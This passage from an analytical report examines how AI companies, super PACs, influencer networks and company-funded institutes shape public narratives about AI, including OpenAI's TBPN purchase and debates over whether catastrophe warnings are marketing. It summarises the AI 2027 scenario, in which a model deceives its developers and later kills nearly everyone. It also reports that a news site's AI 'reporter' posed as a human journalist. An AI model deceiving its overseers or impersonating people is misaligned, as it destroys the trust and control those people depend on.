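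The first is *self-exemption*, in which an author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett considers whether this is ordinary caution and proposes testing whether the caution narrows the claims that follow, as real caution should. Amodei's later claims are as sweeping as they would be without the preface.

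*Teleological naturalization* makes AI seem like the next step in history instead of the result of decisions. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and uses the phrase "deep learning worked" to sum up years of competing research programmes and enormous investments.

In *qualified acknowledgment*, the author admits a risk but doesn't let it affect the conclusion. Altman admits that AI will change jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The last operation, *implicit indispensability*, makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI.

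Barkett's evidence of self-exemption in Altman's essay is a sentence conceding that the story won't be entirely positive, which fits qualified acknowledgment better. A larger problem is that Barkett concludes that the two companies' position pushes their leaders towards this rhetoric without comparing the essays with optimistic writing by people who don't run AI companies. If those writers made the same four moves, the moves would be features of the genre rather than of the companies. Two texts can't settle this, and another reader might label the passages differently. Barkett also has no data on how audiences reacted, and calls the essays attempts to establish a vision without claiming that they succeeded.

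Simple word counts are more objective but measure only how often a term appears. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In the articles from 2024, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. OpenAI does not avoid the subject of danger. But a count can't distinguish a warning that changes a plan from one that is explained away in the next sentence, a distinction Barkett tried to draw.

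Amodei has since become more skeptical of cheerful messages. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he called the public's negative view of AI a crisis of trust and doubted that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would help. He said that most people now see the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive.

### Policy papers and company institutes

OpenAI addressed policymakers more directly in April 2026. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites comments on a 13-page paper and offers research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, for work that builds on the paper's ideas. The paper contains 20 ideas, according to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Eleven concern the economy, including a national investment fund that would pay citizens a share of AI's profits. The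 other nine concern safety and accountability, including audits for a small set of very capable models, a system for reporting accidents and near misses, and "containment playbooks" for AI that is dangerous or out of control. None of the 20 would limit how powerful a model a company may build.

Goldman (2026) reported mixed reactions to OpenAI's paper in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that senators had heard most of the ideas in 2023 and 2024 and that the hard part was building real mechanisms. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and has clashed with OpenAI, liked the proposals for audits and incident reports. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubted that such large reforms would happen without serious political effort, and called the paper "comms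 work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". A more sympathetic article, Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, warned about the company's self-interest but found the paper more comprehensive than anything governments had produced.

OpenAI's earlier conduct gives Leicht's view some support. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' Is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a California safety bill that the company opposed in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports, which are both now among the paper's 20 ideas. OpenAI argued in 2024 that such rules should come from Washington rather than one state, so it hasn't strictly contradicted itself. If OpenAI put money and lobbying behind a federal bill with these requirements, that would be better evidence of its intentions.

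Anthropic founded a permanent organisation for this work, the Anthropic Institute, on March 11, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes it as a business unit. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute, which combines three existing teams that test models for dangerous abilities, study how people use AI, and track its effects on jobs. At the same time, Anthropic expanded its public policy department, which works on the company's own priorities, including export controls.

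Besides the economy, the institute's agenda covers how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion and whether companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each industry. Staff wrote the agenda with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors and is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public mission. The institute promises candour, but neither its launch announcement nor its agenda gives staff a right to publish over management's objections.

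Anthropic's Economic Futures Program began in 2025 with grants to outside researchers, forums and data on how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Economic policy responses* collected proposals from outside experts and sorted them by how severe the economic disruption might be, with a note that they weren't necessarily the company's positions. In July 2026 the program grew into a $200 million research fund. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists its priorities as workplaces, retraining, income support, ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment.

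Google and Microsoft also concentrate on economics. Google's charitable arm committed $15 million to think tanks and universities, according to *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* reports that the company is also hosting David Autor, a prominent labour economist at MIT, for three years. Microsoft calls its AI Economy Institute a "think tank" in the *AI Diffusion Report* (2025). The institute's latest call for proposals, *AI Economy Institute Cohort 3 Open Call* (2026), offers $75,000 each for studies of "frontier firms", businesses that use AI on a large scale. The name makes heavy use of AI sound like leadership, but the call also invites unwelcome findings, such as falling productivity or "workslop", where one employee's quick AI output makes more work for colleagues.

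| Programme | Who sets the questions | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper and grants | OpenAI chose the 20 ideas, and applicants propose work on "these and related" ideas | OpenAI published the paper; its announcement gives no publication terms for grantees |
| Anthropic Institute | Anthropic staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The institute |
| Anthropic's research fund | Anthropic sets five priorities but accepts other proposals | Grantees, whom Anthropic wants to report at key milestones |
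| Google's fellowships and grants | Google picks the general subject | Outside economists, universities and think tanks |
| Microsoft's AI Economy Institute | Microsoft sets the themes, and researchers design the studies | Researchers, in a shared book and open-access journals |

In every row, the company chooses at least the general subject. Outsiders have the most freedom when they write up their results. As with the film competitions, much of a company's influence can come earlier, through the brief.

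### Company money in universities

Academics were worried about industry funding before the current programmes existed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The share was much higher when they also counted past jobs and support during the professors' studies. They did not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. It would also have been hard to find many AI experts without such ties at these four universities.

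Companies have since become even more important to the field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also reported that US government agencies other than defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

The grants can now be very large. Anthropic's fund expects to pay $5 million to $30 million for most projects, so $200 million would support between 7 and 40 of them. It won't consider projects below $1 million or individuals who apply without an institution. Anthropic says that it can't manage many small grants, and large experiments on income support do cost that much. But a research centre that gets $20 million from one company has more to lose by offending it than a professor with a $75,000 grant from Microsoft.

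These programmes mostly fund research on how society should adapt to AI, and much less often on whether companies should build it more slowly. That emphasis isn't necessarily self-serving, since the public mostly worries about everyday matters such as jobs. Companies have also paid for outside work on catastrophic risk. In 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Still, a legislator who relied on the commissioned economic studies would learn far more about retraining workers than about losing control of AI.

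### Scenarios from outside the companies

The best-known scenario from outside the industry is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit funded by donations and led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as its models take over its AI research. In the autumn of 2027, staff find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee must choose whether to continue or slow down. If it continues, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. People keep control if it slows down, though a small group of them gains enormous power.

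*AI 2027* therefore depends on a choice that Anthropic's *2028* leaves out. It also forecasts that AI will speed up AI research dramatically within a few years. The project published its calculations, and critics soon attacked them. One, a physicist who blogs as "titotal", showed that the shape of the model's curve produced early dates almost regardless of the starting data. When the scenario was published, its authors' median estimates were already somewhat later than 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. Most scenarios allow less accountability, because vivid stories with few dates are hard to grade.

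In 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. They varied five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. One scenario featured powerful AI agents that behave unpredictably. Another was called "AI Disappoints", which a company raising money has little reason to publish. None of the five is about a deliberate halt to AI development, so an exercise can leave out that option even without company sponsorship.

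### What developers know

The best argument for company foresight is that developers know things outsiders don't. They can test a model months before its release, they see what customers do with it, and they know how much it speeds up their own research. The Anthropic Institute correctly claims access to "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Officials who planned for AI without that information would be working from old data. Shell's planners were also useful partly because they understood the oil business from the inside.

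AI companies' inside knowledge is mostly about the technology. Engineers who have seen an unreleased model may be the best judges of whether it can break into a bank's computer systems, but they have no special authority on how to tax its profits or how much risk the public should accept. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI's paper deserved attention as a way of setting an agenda, but that the conversation should not "end with the same company that started it".

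Companies can also share their data and let outside researchers choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

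The trial was slow and expensive, and Anthropic hasn't decided whether it can expand it. The terms "accuracy" and "confidential information" could also be interpreted broadly in a dispute. To protect users' privacy, Claude sorted the conversations into categories based on each team's questions, and the researchers received only the categories and percentages. They could not read the conversations to check whether Claude had categorized them correctly.

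## How do pro-industry groups and companies spread reassuring messages?

Few voters read policy papers. To reach them, AI investors and executives have paid for political advertisements, social media posts and, in one case, a talk show. The money often passes through several organisations first, and only some of the payments are public.

The largest of these operations is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported at the group's launch in August 2025 that it would spend $100 million to help AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its launch statement, published in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described it as "the political and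 policy center of gravity for the AI industry". According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI itself is not among these donors, although headlines often call the group "OpenAI's super PAC".

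### From donors to speakers

The money takes two main routes. In the first, Leading the Future passes donations to other super PACs, which buy election advertisements. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) traced most of Leading the Future's payments to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans.

Each of these two groups spends nearly all its money through a single Delaware company. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that this hides who makes the advertisements and sends the messages. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) notes that both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.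 The FEC currently has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

The second route is Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, which advertises about issues rather than candidates. It is a dark-money group, a nonprofit that can spend on political messages without naming its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* therefore couldn't establish whether any AI company or executive had given to it directly. The group buys some advertisements itself and has relied on marketing agencies for others. The agencies offered social media creators money for videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*,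 which recounts reporting by the magazine WIRED.

| Payment | Sum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | $25 million each | Stan, from filings |
| Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future's network | $25 million in 2025 | Bot Mutiny |
| Leading the Future to Think Big and American Mission | $20 million each | Koltai, from filings |
| Think Big to Lantern Production Consultants, Delaware | $21.3 million | Bot Mutiny |
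| American Mission to Summit Ridge Media Group, Delaware | $17.4 million | Bot Mutiny |
| The Delaware companies to the makers of the advertisements | Not public | |
| Leading the Future to Build American AI | $500,000 by the end of 2025 | Transformer, from filings |
| Other donors to Build American AI | Not public | |
| Marketing agencies to influencers | Offers of thousands of dollars per video | IBTimes UK |

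Most of Build American AI's money almost certainly came from donors it hasn't named. The group had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). By November, Leading the Future had paid out only about $52 million in total. Of that, $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* lists another $3 million for a committee in Florida. That left at most about $9 million for everything else, including anything Leading the Future gave Build American AI.

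Published totals for Leading the Future also differ. Koltai gives $125 million for the network, and the group announced in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, had counted just over $75 million by July, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. The lowest figure best fits the network's reported bank balance. Subtracting $52 million from $75 million leaves $23 million, and Stan reports that the network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. The larger totals may include pledges, or gifts that went directly to Build American AI.

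### Election advertisements that leave out AI

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That total includes spending by Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million of the total in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate.

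Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against the candidate Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In an early advertisement, the group argued that laws like this one would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores came second in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law without attracting similar attacks.

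Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by both networks and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience.

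An advertisement about MAGA can't reassure anyone about AI. It may help elect a member of Congress who is grateful to the industry, or discourage other politicians from supporting strict rules. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that a major aim of these groups was to send a message to other candidates. This makes the $79 million a poor measure of what the industry spent to change the public's view of AI.

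The groups' silence about AI also suggests that their strategists thought the subject would lose votes. When the polling firm Data for Progress questioned just over 3,000 people who expected to vote in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

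Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The month before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The $10 million campaign and its "grassroots" supporters

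Build American AI's issue advertising does address AI. In November 2025, Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio (2025), reposting a CNBC report, lists television, digital and social media advertisements, plus 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. Gizmodo described Build American AI as Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot running the campaign. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told CNBC there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach.

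The group later pointed to its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer checked Google's and Meta's advertising records and found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or a little over a dollar per name. Some advertisements asked people to help America's AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Others said that "Congress must act now", which people who want much stricter rules could also support.

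Whether this counts as astroturfing depends on how the group uses the list. Astroturfing means presenting a paid or centrally organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The supporters appear to be real, and campaigns of every kind advertise for members. But typing an email address into a web page is weak evidence of how strongly someone holds a view, and a lawmaker who hears about half a million grassroots advocates will probably imagine more committed supporters. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions.

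The cryptocurrency industry had used the same approach. The exchange Coinbase created a nonprofit, Stand With Crypto, whose members contacted Congress while Fairshake, a super PAC that Coinbase also funded, spent heavily on elections. Transformer notes that people often credit this strategy to Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

### Four kinds of reassurance

Most of the industry's messages about AI stress its benefits, the race with China, the control of its risks, or the faults of its critics.

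Advertising AI's benefits is the simplest approach. In the first phase of Build American AI's influencer campaign, creators posted about family routines and personal productivity and praised American AI. One stood outdoors in front of an American flag and described how AI helped in her daily life. She may have been sincere, since many people find AI useful. But viewers couldn't learn anything about AI's dangers from her, and they might not have learned who had paid, because the posts labeled as ads didn't always make the funder clear.

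In the campaign's second phase, agencies encouraged creators to warn that China's progress in AI could threaten Americans' jobs, privacy and national security. Suggested scripts had them talk about this while cooking or looking after children. This frightening message can still reassure people about American AI, because it presents Chinese AI as the danger and faster work by American companies as the remedy, which makes slowing down look reckless. Competition with China is real, and people with no stake in AI companies worry about it too. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China or the idea of using lifestyle videos for politics.

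Other messages suggest that sensible people are already managing the risks. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead Leading the Future, told Axios that they support candidates who want a national framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Build American AI likewise promised to protect families and the environment in its data centre campaign, which began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin in August 2026. It presented Texas as a model for making companies pay for the power and infrastructure they use.

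The data centre campaign answers a specific worry with a specific policy whose success voters can judge, but the promise of a national framework is much vaguer. Transformer found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never detailed what the framework should contain, while a letter template on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". In a CNBC interview republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for New York's AI law. The group's early advertisement against Bores had attacked that law, but New York's governor negotiated changes before signing it, so the group may have meant different versions. The phrase "users, families, and communities" refers to everyday harms, not to loss of control.

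The fourth kind of message targets the people who give warnings. When Build American AI launched, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". This can work without showing that AI is safe, because listeners who stop trusting the critics may ignore their warnings without considering them. Critics of the industry use the same tactic, as when Bores called its donors "oligarchs". Attacking an opponent's motives is normal in politics, but Bores spoke under his own name, and not all of the industry's defenders do.

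### Tracking links and Urban Legend

The evidence for Build American AI's influencer campaign comes partly from creators whom the agencies approached, some of whom refused the work and described the offers. A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), relied on web links to identify more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which were favourable to the AI industry. Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of AI companies, so the investigators had a reason to look for a scandal, but they also released their data.

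Influencers who earn money from clicks need links that count those clicks. The links in these posts usually began with a shortened address, which redirected almost instantly through a second address, mycreator.studio, to the article. The second address included one code for the influencer and another for the campaign. Philip Dowdell, who led the investigation, searched X for posts with links that passed through mycreator.studio and found more than 8,000, most of them unrelated to AI.

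Dowdell connected the detour to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company on the political right, in two ways. WIRED had already identified another web address that Urban Legend used, and archived links from 2021 showed that it also sent readers through mycreator.studio. One creator who used such links had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with the company. Many of the links also ended in a tag that listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none listed a different source on its own.

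This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that every influencer was paid. According to terms that Dowdell found in a 2023 copy of the company's software, creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. Someone whose followers ignored a link may therefore have earned nothing. But one influencer who had posted more than a hundred of the links openly advertised the arrangement, inviting followers to become paid influencers too.

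Urban Legend's clients are much less certain. At least two dozen of its campaigns concerned AI. The only direct disclosure is a post that described itself as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group supported by David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) describes the Innovation Council's plans for a campaign of that size. The group would have reason to promote its own adviser's articles, but nobody has published evidence that it paid Urban Legend to do so.

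Several campaigns helped the chipmaker Nvidia by promoting its letter on open-weight AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with Jensen Huang, and the sale of its H200 chips to China. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the influencers' combined following at 14 million. That figure is an upper limit on their audience, because many followers never see a given post and some follow several of the accounts. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) was more careful and said the influencers "allegedly" boosted the sales. None of the evidence identifies Nvidia as a client. The Trump administration had approved the exports, so its political allies also had a reason to praise them.

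Some of the campaigns attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Leading the Future's network is unlikely to have paid for attacks on OpenAI, whose president is one of its largest donors, so Urban Legend almost certainly had more than one client interested in AI. Three of the articles it promoted were cautious about the technology. The links show that Urban Legend sells influence to many buyers, and they provide little evidence of a single coordinated industry campaign.

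Some of the articles may have been advertisements too. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Upward News sells native advertising, paid content made to look like the editorial content around it. It published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first tracking link to the article within two and a half hours. The timing suggests planning but doesn't prove that anyone paid for the article. If someone did, readers would have followed a paid recommendation to a paid article, possibly without a label on either. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the sites did not reply.

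### The Wire by Acutus

*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, by Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, concludes that a supposed reporter named Michael Chen was almost certainly software. In spring 2026 Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, to ask for comments on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written exchange. Calvin sent the email to Johnston, who could find no journalist of that name connected with the site.

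The site had opened on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months, without bylines or named editors. It advertised "independent reporting". Johnston ran the articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's own code is better evidence, because such programs can make mistakes. Its developers had left the design of their editing system visible to any visitor. The design included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask.

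The site also exposed its editing records. For a typical article, resolving the problems that an automated reviewer had raised took 44 seconds, and publication followed 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway. At least one person had answered the site's questions in good faith. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to talk to a production of "independent journalists".

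Johnston's case that AI wrote most of the site is therefore convincing, but his case about who paid for it is circumstantial. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the only four X posts that linked to Acutus. Acutus had also quoted Hynes, and some of its articles matched the interests of Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Acutus's articles about AI also criticised Anthropic and state regulation, with arguments similar to Leading the Future's.

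This shows that Leading the Future paid for the articles only if Novus runs Acutus, Targeted Victory ordered the AI coverage, and Targeted Victory did so for Leading the Future and not another client. If each of these claims has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows how several claims can each be likely while the chance that they are all true is only about even.

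The site's other articles make the last two steps harder to judge. Only about 15% of its articles were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms, estate agents' groups and Republican Senate candidates, which fits Johnston's suggestion that a public relations firm was serving many customers. Any of several customers might have wanted articles against AI regulation. Johnston also has a personal stake, because he believes the same political network attacked him through an anonymous account. He wrote only that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus, though the headline was stronger.

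The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* spread the story more widely but relied on Johnston's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither article includes a reply from Novus, Targeted Victory or Leading the Future. An invoice or testimony from someone who worked on the site would settle the matter.

The site has no known sponsor, but it shows how cheap such an operation has become. One article was about John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner who had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. A human reporter could have done this too, but software can do it to hundreds of critics.

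### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

OpenAI moved into media openly on April 2, 2026, when it bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live technology talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays present it in the style of a sports programme, and their guests have included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The audience is fairly small but includes many people who run or invest in technology companies.

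OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protects this independence. In the same announcement, OpenAI placed TBPN in its strategy organisation, where it reports to Chris Lehane, the company's political strategist, and said the team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. The hosts are thus supposed to both cover OpenAI independently and help promote it.

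OpenAI and TBPN both insist that the show can stay independent. In Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, Altman says of the hosts, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us", and Coogan argues that hosts of a live show don't need anyone's approval for what they say. Coogan also told viewers that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years. In Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), Lehane makes the more practical argument that the show will be more effective the more people recognise it as independent.

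Lehane is probably right, and this gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise. If viewers decided that TBPN had become an advertisement, OpenAI would have wasted its money. But that only discourages interference that viewers would notice. The hosts could drop a hostile guest or spend less time on an embarrassing story without instruction from Lehane, because they know who pays them. OpenAI has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell who would enforce the guarantee or what would happen if the company wanted to replace the hosts.

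TBPN was also to lose its other source of income, advertising. It had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but the new owner planned to close the advertising business, Axios reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI reportedly paid in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be 20 times the expected revenue for 2025, a strange price for a business whose income the buyer planned to give up. OpenAI was paying for the hosts' skills and their access to an influential audience. Lehane told Semafor that a big focus was giving the hosts the resources to reach many more people.

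None of this shows that TBPN's coverage has changed. Someone could check by comparing broadcasts from before and after April 2026, looking at how often the hosts criticise OpenAI, how they treat its accidents and lawsuits, and whether executives from Anthropic and Google still come on the show. Axios raised this last question when the deal was announced, since competitors may not want to give interviews to a programme that OpenAI owns. If they stay away, viewers would hear mostly from OpenAI and its partners, even if nobody at OpenAI interfered with the show.

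## Are warnings about catastrophic AI also a sponsored narrative?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings are sponsored narratives too, because executives who warn about AI have as much of a stake in how people see it as executives who praise it. Some critics go further and argue that companies issue the warnings because they profit from them.

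### The critics' argument

The argument has three premises, and someone could accept any one of them without the others:

1. Calling AI dangerous makes it look powerful, which attracts investors, customers and staff.
2. Talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
3. Frightened governments write rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

The word "criti-hype" comes from a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. It refers to criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and then presents the product as a menace, which spreads the exaggeration. Vinsel was complaining mostly about academics and journalists, who weren't paid to do it. Vice later had him on a podcast episode that covered AI doom, and added a commercial motive by suggesting that people predict ruin when "they're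 selling something".

In a post on October 14, 2025, Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Sacks was replying to Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks had a stake of his own, since he invests in technology companies and wanted fewer state AI laws.

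In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) combine all three premises into one theory. They start from sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the media exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, and the resulting controls outlast the panic. Usually outsiders make the accusations, and their target is a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix call AI alarmism a form of marketing. They argue that this panic is inverted, because the people who make the product are also the ones raising the alarm.

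### Fear as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful case that warnings about catastrophic AI help to sell it. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and the people warning about them sincere. But AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public. Serazio argues that saying the technology could end civilisation makes it sound powerful enough to be worth investing in.

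OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, fits this account. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because people might misuse it. This was reasonable when nobody knew what would happen, but it was also good publicity, attracting far more press coverage than a slightly better text generator would have. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

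Consumer advertising fits less well with the claim that warnings about AI are a form of marketing. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, some of it should appear in companies' advertisements.

Executives have also softened some of their warnings as their companies prepare to sell shares. Amodei once predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce, and Altman has made a similar change, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). But their warnings about losing control of AI have become more dire over the same period, so the coming share sales don't easily explain both changes. Luccioni and LaCroix list a headline about Anthropic mentioning "existential risks to humanity"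 in a filing, but a warning in a share prospectus isn't good evidence of marketing. US law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue a company that leaves one out.

Anthropic's reputation for taking AI's dangers seriously probably helps it hire. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic within two weeks. The same reputation can also make staff harder to keep. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he believed the company's warnings.

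Among the wider public, the warnings may do companies more harm than good. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's statements for turning people against AI, and that Amodei rejected the criticism. Baker and Serazio can both be right if the warnings make AI seem powerful to investors but dangerous to voters. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter, so public distrust hasn't kept its customers away. But that growth could be due to coding tools that work well rather than to warnings about extinction. A better test would be to show business customers or investors different statements about the same product and compare how much they were willing to pay.

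### The distraction hypothesis

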